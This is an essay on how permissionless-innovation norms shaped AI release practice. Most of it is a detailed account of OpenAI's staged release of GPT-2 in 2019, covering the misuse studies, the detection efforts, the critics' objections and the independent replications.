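# Permissionless innovation in AI: release decisions and resistance to review before deployment

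## Where permissionless innovation came from and how AI research took it up

Permissionless innovation is the norm that people may build and release new technology without prior approval, and that society deals with problems afterwards. It took shape among software developers and internet engineers, and since the 2010s it has been a common slogan in American technology policy. It is usually contrasted with the precautionary principle, which requires whoever introduces a risky technology to show first that it is acceptably safe. Governments apply a precautionary rule to new medicines, but not to most websites and phone apps or, for most of their history, to AI systems.

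In AI the norm bears above all on the moment of release. Pre-deployment review is any examination of a model (a trained AI system) by someone other than its developer before release, whether voluntary or required. People who resist such review often appeal to permissionless innovation, but the phrase covers at least four separate ideas:

- No gatekeeper may stop a builder. Internet engineers drew this from the way their network works.
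- Rules follow proven harm. This was the policy of the United States government towards online commerce in the 1990s.
- Developers and researchers publish code and results by default. Free software and academic science both have this custom, for different reasons.
- Developers release products early and fix them later. This is a working method from open-source programming.

A person can hold any one of these four views without holding the others. A company may keep its models secret and still oppose a law requiring a permit to build them, and an academic may publish all their code but want strict safety testing for commercial products. Later disputes over AI have often treated the four as one, so it helps to know where each came from and what it depended on.

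### Networks without gatekeepers

The idea that no gatekeeper may stop a builder began as a technical argument about where in a network to put its functions. Kempf and Austein (2004), in *The Rise of the Middle and the Future of End-to-End*, traced the argument's history for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical design. The end-to-end principle originally held that a network cannot fully provide certain functions by itself, because they require information that only the programs at the two ends have. Guaranteed delivery is one example. The ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, sent back a message each time it delivered a packet of data, but this message could not tell the sender whether the receiving machine had properly processed the packet. The two ends had to check that themselves anyway, so the network could leave the job to them and mainly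 carry data.

This first version of the principle did not mention innovation, which engineers only later came to value as one of its benefits. If the network only carries packets, an inventor can introduce a new service without changing the network or getting the consent of the people who run it. By 2004 Kempf and Austein counted the protection of innovation as one of the principle's two main benefits, alongside reliability. They observed that persuading a string of internet providers to modify their equipment is far harder than putting up a web page.

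The web is the standard example of permissionless innovation. Tim Berners-Lee invented it in 1989 as a program that ran on top of the existing internet. In *Act now to save the internet as we know it*, Berners-Lee (2017) recalled that he paid no fee and asked nobody's permission to make it available. He wrote the software and plugged his computer into the network, and other people downloaded the programs and started using them. Daigle (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, an essay for the Internet Society, contrasted this with the older telephone networks, where only the local operator could offer a new service, under strict regulation.

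Accounts of permissionless innovation tend to leave out that the academic and government bodies running the early internet banned commercial use. The network had few users, mostly researchers who trusted one another. Berners-Lee needed no operator's consent partly because he was a researcher sharing a research tool. Kempf and Austein thought the loss of trust among users was perhaps the most important change in the internet since then, and traced firewalls and other security checkpoints to it.

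The origin of the phrase "permissionless innovation" is uncertain. Some people credit Grace Hopper, a computer scientist and US Navy rear admiral who liked to say that forgiveness is easier to get than permission, but she does not seem to have used the phrase. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, did use it. In October 2009 he and four other internet pioneers wrote to the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator. One of the four was David Reed, an author of the papers that first set out the end-to-end principle. In this *FCC Net Neutrality Letter* by Cerf, Crocker, Reed and colleagues (2009), they declared themselves advocates of "permissionless innovation" and supported a new government rule to stop internet providers from discriminating among the services they carried. Cerf wanted a regulator to ensure that nobody had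 to ask internet providers for permission.

That usage annoyed people who understood the phrase as a slogan against regulation. *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"*, a rebuttal from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research centre sceptical of such rules, argues that paying to use someone else's network is no different from needing a landlord's permission to rent a shop, which nobody complains about. It is concerned instead with needing the government's permission. After publication, the centre added an update conceding that Cerf had coined the term with private obstacles in mind. It kept its own meaning anyway and readily accepted that this was the "bastardized" one.

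This disagreement matters for AI because AI also has private gatekeepers. A start-up that builds its product on another company's model, accessed through that company's servers, needs the company's continued consent, much as a website depends on an internet provider. A closed AI laboratory can therefore obstruct permissionless innovation in Cerf's sense of the phrase, but only a government can do so in ICLE's sense.

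Neither sense exempted builders from ordinary law. In 2014, delegates at NETmundial, an international meeting on internet governance in Brazil, were considering a text that endorsed permissionless innovation, and some commenters read the phrase as an attack on the rule of law and on copyright. Daigle replied that builders had always been assumed to follow technical standards, normal operating practice and local laws.

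### Rules after harm

The idea that rules should wait for proven harm had its clearest official statement in July 1997, when the Clinton White House published a framework for electronic commerce. It set out five principles:

1. The private sector should lead.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions.
3. Where government must act, it should aim for a simple and predictable legal environment.
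4. Governments should recognise what is peculiar to the internet, and should not assume that sixty years of telephone and broadcasting rules fit it.
5. The legal rules should be consistent across borders.

The framework listed licensing requirements for service providers among the kinds of regulation to prevent. One reason was that technology moved too fast for government rules, which were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". That argument has come back in nearly every later debate about AI.

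President Clinton directed the heads of federal agencies to let the principles guide any future action on electronic commerce (*Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997). W3C (1997), the web's standards body, described them as similar to the principles behind its technical work.

The framework, the founding document of this tradition, was less hands-off than its reputation. The administration preferred that industry regulate itself on privacy, but it warned that it would reconsider if this failed and said government might have to act on data collected from children. It also wanted strong enforcement of copyright and patents. It had loosened export controls on commercial encryption products, but because officials saw a serious security risk in encryption, it also promoted "key recovery", which would let law enforcement obtain the keys to encrypted messages.

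Congress had already passed the other main law of the period, Section 230, as part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. It protects online services from liability for most of what their users post. This differs from what the 1997 framework does, though admirers often present the two as a single policy. Waiting for harm before making rules is reasonable only if someone can be held to account once the harm arrives, usually through a lawsuit. Section 230 closed off many such lawsuits. Whatever its merits for online speech, it went beyond removing the need for permission in advance and also removed part of the remedy afterwards.

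### Open code and early release

Free software added two further ideas, sharing source code (the human-readable text of a program) and releasing early. In 1983 the programmer Richard Stallman began a project to write an operating system that anyone could run, study, change and pass on, and the licences he devised made sharing the source code a matter of principle. Releasing early had a more practical motive. Eric Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997) described how Linus Torvalds developed Linux, sometimes releasing more than one new version in a day. Raymond advised developers to release early, release often and listen to users, on the theory that many users will find faults faster than a small team working in private.

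The method works only if faults in early versions are tolerable, users report them, and corrected versions replace the faulty ones. Linux met all three conditions in its first years, since its users were largely programmers who knew that early versions could have faults.

Publishing code also gained a constitutional defence. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it. The US government classed encryption software as a munition and told him he needed a licence. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. United States* a federal judge held in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. A Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official approval before speaking. The administration that defended the scheme had also published the framework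 for electronic commerce.

*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than people who cite it sometimes suggest. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case before more judges, the government relaxed its export rules in 2000, and no final appellate ruling followed. The panel had also ruled narrowly. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas to one another, but it declined to hold that all software is expressive. A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers that no human wrote or can read as an argument, so the panel's reasoning does not obviously apply. The dispute offers a stronger political lesson. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane recalled that government attempts to control cryptographic research turned into a free-speech fight, and suggested that controls on AI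 research could meet a similar backlash.

### Thierer's argument

Adam Thierer did the most to turn these customs into a general theory of regulation. He is a policy analyst who worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, and later at the R Street Institute in Washington. He argues that governments should permit experiments with new technologies and business models unless someone can make a "compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm to society. If problems develop, people address them later. The burden of proof therefore rests on whoever wants to restrict an invention.

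In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer contrasts permissionless innovation with the precautionary principle. He treats a declaration from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, Wisconsin, as the classic statement of that principle. The signatories wrote that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect, and that the activity's proponents should bear the burden of proof. In Thierer's stricter paraphrase, innovators must prove that their products will not cause "any theoretical harms". Few regulators have ever applied a test like that, and much of his case is easier to make against the paraphrase than against the original.

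The case for permissionless innovation rests on how people learn. Engineers find out what is wrong with a design mostly by using it, and each failure teaches them something that makes the next version cheaper, better or safer. A rule that keeps them from trying a design also keeps them from learning these things. The loss is hard to see because nobody can point to a product that never appeared. Thierer also distrusts regulators' foresight, expecting them to guard against dangers that never arrive and miss others that nobody thought of. He would rather rely on remedies after the fact, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer-protection law, together with informal standards that industry and government work out between them.

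Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017) applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, prompted by a White House request for public comment the year before. They noted that the most critical respondents worried less about lost jobs than about discrimination by algorithms, and that several wanted ethics bodies or government oversight to prevent it. A White House report of the same period had proposed "equal opportunity by design", which would require programmers to build in safeguards against discrimination from the start of development. Thierer and colleagues objected that this could give regulators control over every stage of writing and testing code. They offered the commercial internet of the 1990s as an alternative model, which they argued showed that government could address such worries without stifling a new industry.

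One of their premises has held up poorly. They expected most AI of the next few decades to remain "weak and highly specialized", like a trading program that cannot plan a route through traffic. Three years later, OpenAI released GPT-3, which could do many kinds of writing task. The error supports Thierer's view that nobody forecasts technology well. It also weakens the analogy, because a regulator can wait to see what a specialised product does, whereas a general-purpose system has uses that its own developer has not listed.

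Thierer never claimed that the default should hold everywhere, and in 2022 he accepted the strictest precaution for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" or a direct threat to life and limb. His examples were autonomous weapons, perhaps some police uses of algorithmic profiling, and, outside AI, certain uses of nuclear and chemical technology. He did not say how many of these conditions a technology must meet. The exception is broad if one is enough, because it could then cover harms that are irreversible but unlikely, but if a technology must meet nearly all of them, hardly any new technology would qualify before the damage is done. Much of the later argument about advanced AI is about these conditions, although the participants rarely describe it that way.

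### Objections and replies

Critics' first complaint is that the terms are vague. Thierer's definition does not settle what makes a case "compelling", what counts as serious harm, or who decides. He largely concedes this, acknowledging that people have no agreed definition of technological harm. But he replies that defenders of precaution have the same problem, and that their principle gives regulators no guidance on when to apply it or how to weigh its drawbacks. His answer to both problems is better risk analysis, in which critics of a technology must weigh its probable harms against the benefits lost by restricting it. This is fair up to a point, but when the evidence is too thin to settle the comparison, the side with the burden of proof loses, and Thierer puts that burden on the critics.

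The history is also open to challenge. If the internet is the model for permissionless innovation, that model began as a publicly funded and publicly managed project in which commerce was forbidden. The Clinton White House admitted in its framework that government had helped to finance the early internet, and added that the private sector had since driven its expansion. Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, similarly wrote that only government agencies, universities and a few other large organisations could use the network until the Clinton administration opened it to business, after which it flourished. He also pointed out that computing was "born free", with no regulator of its own, so Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no licence to sell a computer or a program. Both accounts can be true, because who paid for a network is a separate question from who may veto a new use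 of it. But the public origins do undermine the stronger claim that the internet succeeded because government stayed away, since government built it first and the engineers it paid chose the open design.

Thierer's remaining difficulty is that trial and error can hurt people who never agreed to the risk, such as a job applicant rejected by a faulty algorithm. It is more attractive when the people taking the risk are also the ones who get hurt, like the Wright brothers, whom he likes to cite. Thierer replies that the law already offers remedies to people harmed without their consent, and that delay also has victims who did not choose it, such as patients who wait longer for a useful diagnostic tool. Thierer and colleagues used a version of the second argument against "equal opportunity by design", arguing that it could slow the technologies that its authors hoped would reduce inequality.

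The second reply is the better one. Remedies after the fact require a victim who knows what happened, a defendant whom a court can reach, and a loss that money can compensate. Some of the harms people fear from AI meet none of these conditions. Shevlane describes a common division of AI risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks, which are gradual effects on employment, the stability of nuclear deterrence or the staying power of authoritarian governments. An accident may produce a plaintiff and a defendant, though the culprit in a case of misuse may be anonymous or abroad. A structural harm may produce no plaintiff or defendant at all, in which case addressing it later means passing new legislation after the technology has spread.

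### The exception inside software

Even programmers do not always publish at once. A researcher who finds a security flaw in a program usually follows coordinated disclosure, reporting the flaw privately to the maker and publishing the details only after the maker has prepared a fix. This is meant to keep attackers from learning of the flaw before users can protect themselves.

The custom grew out of accidents and disputes. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, the first program to spread itself widely across the internet, and it disrupted much of the network. Researchers at Berkeley recovered its code, and according to Shevlane the US Department of Defense reportedly urged them not to publish it. The department's research agency then paid to set up a centre to coordinate the defence, which became the CERT Coordination Center. Many security experts disliked the secrecy that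 followed. They complained that software companies sat on reports for months and that only open publication made them hurry. The compromise was a deadline, after which the researcher usually publishes whether or not the flaw has been fixed. CERT settled on 45 days as its normal period, and Google's security team Project Zero later adopted 90.

The deadline gives the software maker time to fix the flaw but no veto over publication, which remains the normal outcome. This is an attractive precedent for AI because it comes from the same culture that objects to gatekeepers. But it depends on someone being responsible for the faulty program and able to repair it, and on the repair removing most of the danger. If a language model turns out to be good at writing fraudulent letters, no company can issue a patch that protects the people who receive them. A delay may give society time to prepare, but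 nobody can say what would count as being ready, so it is hard to know when the delay should end.

### How machine learning came to publish by default

Machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, became more open in steps, starting with access to research papers. In 2001 forty editors and board members of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned in protest at its commercial publisher's subscription prices, which they said kept readers out. They backed the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, a new journal that was free to read online. Researchers also began posting papers without waiting for peer review, using arXiv, a free server that physicists had set up in 1991.

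Researchers often could not repeat an experiment from the paper alone. In 2007 *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning*, by Sören Sonnenburg and fifteen co-authors, argued that researchers could not properly check or compare one another's methods without the code. One co-author was Yann LeCun, who would later lead AI research at Facebook. The journal that the resignations had helped to establish opened a section for software. By 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, was asking authors to submit code for main results that depended on experiments.

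The next step was to publish the trained model. Shevlane explains why researchers came to expect it. Anyone who has the code for a small model can repeat the training, but training a large one may take weeks and cost thousands of dollars or far more, so most people have little use for the code alone. They also need the weights, a very long list of numbers that set the strength of the connections between the network's artificial neurons. Training is the process of finding good values for these numbers. The file of weights and a short program describing the network's structure together make up the model.

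In November 2018, Google gave away BERT, a language model that other people could adapt to tasks such as answering questions about a text. It put the code and weights online under a licence that allowed commercial use. Google had trained the larger version, which had about 340 million weights, for four days on 64 of its specialised chips. Users did not have to repeat that training, and could adapt the model to a new task in a few hours on a single graphics processor. The release caused none of the alarm that greeted GPT-2, a model that could write fluent text, three months later.

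The same property makes published weights impossible to recall. Each download is a complete working copy that runs on the user's own machine with no connection to the publisher, who cannot see what the user does with it or switch it off. The user can train it further, which may remove the publisher's restraints, and can post the altered version elsewhere. The copies remain if the publisher deletes the original, and users can keep them even if the publisher issues a safer version. By contrast, a company that runs a model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it within hours. A developer who publishes weights by default therefore gives up much of the ability to fix problems later.

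Shevlane gives good reasons to think that a large part of permissionless innovation in AI came from science rather than internet culture. He borrows the term "knowledge-control regime" from the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner. It means a set of rules or customs, such as patents or military secrecy, that settles who may have, use or pass on a piece of knowledge, and who owes it to whom. In AI research the dominant regime is the conference paper. Reviewers judge a paper on its scientific merit, and once it appears nobody owns the ideas in it. Its authors can demand a citation but cannot stop anyone from using the work. Publication brings jobs, promotion and standing, and researchers organise their working year around submission deadlines.

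Sharing code and models developed as an extension of that regime. Researchers treat code somewhat as a biologist treats a laboratory notebook, and they publish a model so that others can verify that it performs as the paper claims. They finish the work and write it up before uploading it, with a link to the paper and a note on how to cite it, rather than developing it in public as Torvalds developed Linux. This practice has very little to do with Raymond's early release.

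The scientific and internet norms also differ in whether they oblige people to share their work. Shevlane uses a legal distinction between a duty, which someone else has a right to see performed, and a privilege, which is a freedom that nobody else has a right to block. The internet norm gives builders a privilege to release, while the scientific norm is closer to a duty, so colleagues may complain if an author does not share. A laboratory that decides to withhold its own model therefore breaks with the scientific norm but does not violate permissionless innovation, because nobody stopped it from releasing.

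Companies followed the scientific custom to a surprising degree, but not completely. Google's AI researchers had 178 papers at NeurIPS in 2020, more than any university group, yet Google kept some of its large datasets private. Shevlane was unsure why technology companies paid for so much open research. He gave prestige and access to in-house experts as possible reasons. He also suggested that the companies might be waiting for AI to become more commercially valuable, and would then become less academic. His evidence comes mainly from 42 interviews, held between 2019 and 2021, with people who were probably more interested in risk than most of their colleagues, so it is better evidence of how the custom worked than of how widely researchers believed in it.

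Scientists do not always publish by default. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw the atomic bomb, urged colleagues to keep quiet about nuclear chain reactions, and the American government later imposed strict secrecy during the war. In 2011 a federal advisory board recommended against publishing two papers on how to make the H5N1 influenza virus spread more easily between mammals, but it reversed its position the following year and both papers appeared. Shevlane found that AI differed from these fields because the state had no part in decisions about publication. The field's own customs also gave no particular role to risks to society. Reviewers checked whether a model worked as well as claimed and whether the paper cited the right people. He knew of no attempt to change this before February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 and held back the full model.

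## GPT-2's staged release, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 but withheld most of it. It had trained the model only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could produce a page of fairly coherent prose by predicting one word after another. In the best-known sample, the model was given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and continued them as a news story, quoting an invented expert, Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. Most output was less impressive. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that even on subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit, only about half the samples were reasonable, and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

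GPT-2 came in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion weights. (OpenAI first gave the three smaller counts as 117, 345 and 762 million, and some accounts still use those figures.) In February 2019, OpenAI published a scientific paper, the smallest model and the code for generating text. It withheld the three larger models, the training data and the training code. It said it feared people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, such as misleading news articles, faked social media posts and phishing emails. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected some other researchers to be able to reproduce the model, but thought withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time for discussion.

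Some of OpenAI's staff had been considering such a step for a year. In 2018 they wrote a report on malicious uses of AI with academics at Oxford and Cambridge, which raised the question of whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings. A senior member of the laboratory told Shevlane about sitting in an airport with GPT-2 on a laptop, generating fake news about Theresa May and Miley Cyrus, and about the alarm among colleagues who saw the results. The same person said withholding the model was also "a symbolic thing", meant to start changing publication habits before much stronger models arrived. OpenAI also wanted to speak before Google did. In January 2019 Google researchers had listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a similar system, and OpenAI's staff expected Google to release its work in the ordinary way.

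### Four releases in nine months

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. In May, it introduced the term "staged release" for releasing a family of models gradually, with time after each stage to study the effects.

| Model | Released | Published around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 14 February 2019 | Scientific paper, code for generating text |
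| 355 million | May 2019 | Large sets of sample text from all four models |
| 774 million | 20 August 2019 | Technical report, model agreement for sharing with other organisations |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | Detector for GPT-2's text |

At each stage, OpenAI considered how much the next model would add to what people could already do. In May, it judged that the 355-million-parameter model carried a higher risk of misuse than the smallest model, but a much lower risk than the largest. It also judged that many other groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million one, so other groups' ability to match its models counted in favour of release from an early stage.

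OpenAI also shared the unreleased models with a few outside researchers, and in August it named four partners. Cornell University was studying whether people believe machine-written disinformation. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was looking for biases in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin was testing whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after the model was trained further on a specialized subject.

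This was an early, voluntary form of pre-deployment review, since outsiders examined the largest model months before the public could download it. But OpenAI chose the reviewers, approved their projects and kept the release decision for itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, later noted that reviewers in such arrangements may appear to risk losing their early access if they publish unflattering results. It suggested that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors decide who gets early access.

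### The evidence

Irene Solaiman and colleagues published the fullest account of what OpenAI and its partners found, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, in August 2019 and revised it that November.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell ran two experiments on whether readers believe GPT-2's articles. The first imitated a disinformation operation in which a person generates many samples and picks some to publish. In one group of readers, 72 per cent judged the articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. The second used automatically generated texts, with 200 respondents for each model. Respondents gave the 355-million-parameter model an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the largest model 6.91. The footnotes in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language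 Models* are inconsistent about how the researchers picked the texts, and the two experiments used different measures, so their results are hard to compare.

OpenAI drew different lessons from the two experiments. In its August post releasing a model, it wrote that the first result had made it generally more cautious about releasing language models. In November it treated the small gap between the two largest models, 0.19 points, as a reason to publish the largest. That gap is a fair measure of what the final release would add, but it leaves out the 0.65-point rise between the 355-million-parameter model and the one published in August. A developer who compares each new model only with the last one released can reach almost any level of capability in steps that each seem too small to justify withholding a model. Neither experiment measured OpenAI's main worry, the effect of a whole campaign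 on what people believe or how they vote.

The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. This showed that an extremist group could adapt the model, but not that any group wanted to or would gain much from doing so.

Detection was the main hope for defence. OpenAI adapted an existing language model, RoBERTa, to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages, and it caught about 95 per cent of the text from the largest GPT-2 model. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. To see why, suppose a website checks a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, with a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the machine's posts but also flag 49,500 by humans,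 so more than four out of five flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag only 990.

Detection accuracy also depended on how people used the model. The simplest way to generate text is to choose each word from a short list of the most likely ones, which makes the text predictable and easy to spot. Other ways of choosing words make it harder to detect, as does training the model further. OpenAI found that text from larger models was harder to detect, but that detectors were more reliable if they were trained on it. It therefore cited better detection as a reason to publish the largest model, a similar argument to the one its critics had made since February. It also published the detector, while admitting that this would help people evade it.

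OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 and found people discussing it as a tool for spam and phishing, but nobody using it that way or writing code to do so. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. This is a serious limitation, because OpenAI could not see what people did with copies on their own machines, a competent propagandist would hide their use of the model, and the 774-million-parameter model had been public for only eleven weeks. Useful applications were easier to find. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) listed code completion, help with grammar and medical question-answering.

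### Objections to withholding the model

The most detailed criticism in February came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online. It complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model but not academics, and that alarming headlines followed. It also objected that OpenAI had published a bulleted list of dangers without a rigorous assessment, and that nobody else could check those dangers or look for remedies without the model. Companies already had commercial reasons to keep data and code private, while the custom of open publication put social pressure on them to share. EFF feared that if a respected laboratory could drop this custom on its own judgement, others might feel free to do the same.

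The demand for evidence of harm resembles Thierer's rule that whoever wants a restriction bears the burden of proof, although in this case OpenAI was only restricting itself. EFF had a sound point about the quality of the assessment. It proposed giving academics full access, which would have helped them supply the missing evidence, but a model that thousands of academics can download is nearly public.

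Other critics denied that GPT-2 was new enough to be dangerous. One researcher noted on Twitter that it had improved the record on a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text by 0.8 points and joked, "So it's dangerous now." Shevlane argues that AI research advances in small steps spread over many papers, so a laboratory can rarely show that a danger began with one model. A laboratory that says it has built something dangerously new is also claiming scientific credit, and university researchers already thought industrial laboratories took too much of it.

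Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University who had worked on similar systems, accepted in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that the method was not new but thought the result was. He remembered searching through one model's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence. On this view, the critics were measuring the wrong thing, because a modest gain on a test of word prediction had made the text much more likely to pass for human writing.

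Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. Lowe, who had been an intern at OpenAI and knew some of the people involved, took the charge seriously. OpenAI had courted journalists, and as a non-profit it could expect attention to bring in donations. He conceded that outsiders could not know OpenAI's main motive, but he believed his former colleagues and thought the questions they raised deserved an answer even if his colleagues were greedy. The suspicion persisted because OpenAI was moving away from its non-profit status and raising capital during 2019.

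In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2019) suggested that a laboratory could address doubts about its motives by keeping a model private but being open about what it can do and why it is being withheld. Others could then weigh the technology's commercial and security benefits against the credibility of the stated concerns. This works better for a long-established laboratory with a record to check than for a first attempt, and it still relies on the laboratory's own description of the model. Crootof was not a wholly detached observer, since she had commented on a draft of OpenAI's announcement.

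### The argument for delay

The best defence of OpenAI held even if GPT-2 was harmless. Lowe asked readers to imagine a free program that could write unlimited human-quality text on request. Governments already paid people to post comments, and such a program would let them post far more and let groups with less money do the same. He argued that if machine learning would one day produce one, researchers should work out beforehand how to release it. He proposed a workshop at a large conference and a safety checklist for authors. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, made a similar case to MIT Technology Review in August. He said the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed.

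OpenAI had also called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", another name for the coordinated disclosure of security flaws. EFF thought the comparison was useless because there was no software maker to fix the problem, OpenAI had set no date for publication, and waiting would not reduce the risk.

Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, made a more modest version of the comparison. Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop some of the methods behind such models. He pointed out that security researchers also object to surprise, because a "zero-day" attack does damage when nobody has had time to prepare. People had ignored his warnings about language models until OpenAI showed them a working one, so a pause between the demonstration and the release had some value even though there was nothing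 to patch.

His support was qualified, though. He estimated that training GPT-2 in a month would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, perhaps twice that with mistakes. A foreign government planning to interfere in an election could easily afford this, but small organisations that might build defences could not. Withholding the model would therefore delay the people he feared least and hold back some of the people he wanted to help. He ended by saying that he did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

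Howard's argument for delay withstands EFF's objections better than OpenAI's own. From May, OpenAI was releasing the model in stages, though without firm dates, and preparation can be useful even without a patch. But supporters of Howard's argument have to say what people will do with the extra time. OpenAI used it to commission studies and build a detector, which fell short of the company's own standard.

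### Why staged release needs coordination

One laboratory can slow the spread of a model only if everyone else who could build it also waits. That was unlikely with GPT-2, because OpenAI had described its methods in a paper, the training text came from the public web, and the main obstacle was the cost of computing. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

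Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, were among the first to face the choice. In late May, after less than two months' work, they announced Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news for study. Readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team did not post the largest version online, partly out of respect for OpenAI's concerns, but it published the training code and sent the full model to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching for their names on Google.

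Zellers thought the greatest danger was keeping such models from researchers, who needed them to build detectors. Shevlane asked him whether handing out a thousand machine guns and a thousand bulletproof vests would make the world safer. Zellers said he would give machine guns to researchers, but not to everyone. His reply is more reasonable than it sounds, because a model that writes fake news can also help detect it, as Grover did. But it doesn't address who would run the detectors or whether readers would care about the results.

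In June Connor Leahy, a German undergraduate, announced that he had copied the largest GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. He thought of himself as a hacker, distrusted authority and assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and estimated that OpenAI's published code had given him 80 per cent of what he needed.

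By the next day Clark and some of GPT-2's authors were on a call with Leahy, explaining how propagandists might use the model. They weakened his confidence but did not persuade him. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, then told Leahy that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little harm in itself. He argued that it mattered more whether researchers learned to respect a colleague who asked for more time, because one day someone would build a truly dangerous system. Leahy reversed his decision at once, not wanting to become famous as the first person who refused to cooperate. His restraint had no practical effect on misuse, because his copy was far worse than he had thought, apparently weaker than even the smallest model OpenAI had published.

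The first good copy appeared on 22 August, two days after OpenAI noted that nobody had published a model of the largest size. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students in computer science at Brown University, put it online under the title *We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*. In most tests it was slightly worse than OpenAI's largest model and better than the second largest. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing, but most of it went on variations that did not help, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could replicate the model for under $10,000. Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model that was easier to steer, and the Grover team released its full model.

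OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-2 helped prompt two groups to build their own models. Zellers's group had asked for access, but OpenAI offered only a limited demonstration of one of the smaller versions, which was useless for the research they had in mind. Gokaslan and Cohen had also wanted to study the model and could not get it.

Google had a commercial reason to help them, because it was competing with the chip maker Nvidia and every large model that researchers trained on Google's chips made the same hardware easier for others to use. Its cloud computing team gave Leahy free use of machines worth about $43,000, after he had nearly given up for lack of computer memory. It also supplied the Brown students, but asked them to publish quietly. Competition over hardware sales therefore contributed as much to the two best-known copies of GPT-2 as any belief in openness did.

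Other organisations did wait. Hugging Face, a start-up committed to open-source AI, declined to publish a larger model until OpenAI had. It told Shevlane that publishing first would have been unfair, given how much it had borrowed from OpenAI, and that it expected the wait to be short. AI21 Labs in Israel thought OpenAI exaggerated the risk of fake news but followed its schedule out of respect for colleagues. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code without the weights. An OpenAI employee said Nvidia did this because it feared bad publicity. Shevlane found that companies were better placed than universities to hold back a release. Companies review papers before publication and employ lawyers, policy staff and press officers, whereas a professor or student usually needs nobody's approval.

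He judged the result a partial success. He estimated that it took four to seven months before a malicious actor could download a model close to the largest GPT-2, longer than the month or two that an assistant professor at New York University had predicted a single person with enough computing power would need. Over the following year, Google, Microsoft and Facebook also withheld some models because of possible misuse, usually without saying much about it. OpenAI could see this as the start of a new norm, but EFF had warned about it.

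### How researchers saw their responsibility

The disagreement over GPT-2 was often about whose job it was to prevent harm. Some of the AI researchers Shevlane interviewed saw their work as knowledge and believed that knowledge was good for the world. The most senior researcher at a large industrial laboratory could not think of a case in which publishing a model would do more harm than good. This view is hard to defend for a file of weights, because people can run the model even if they learn almost nothing from the file. Shevlane asked a few researchers how much AI research could be relevant to surveillance, and one answered, "in principle, all of it, probably".

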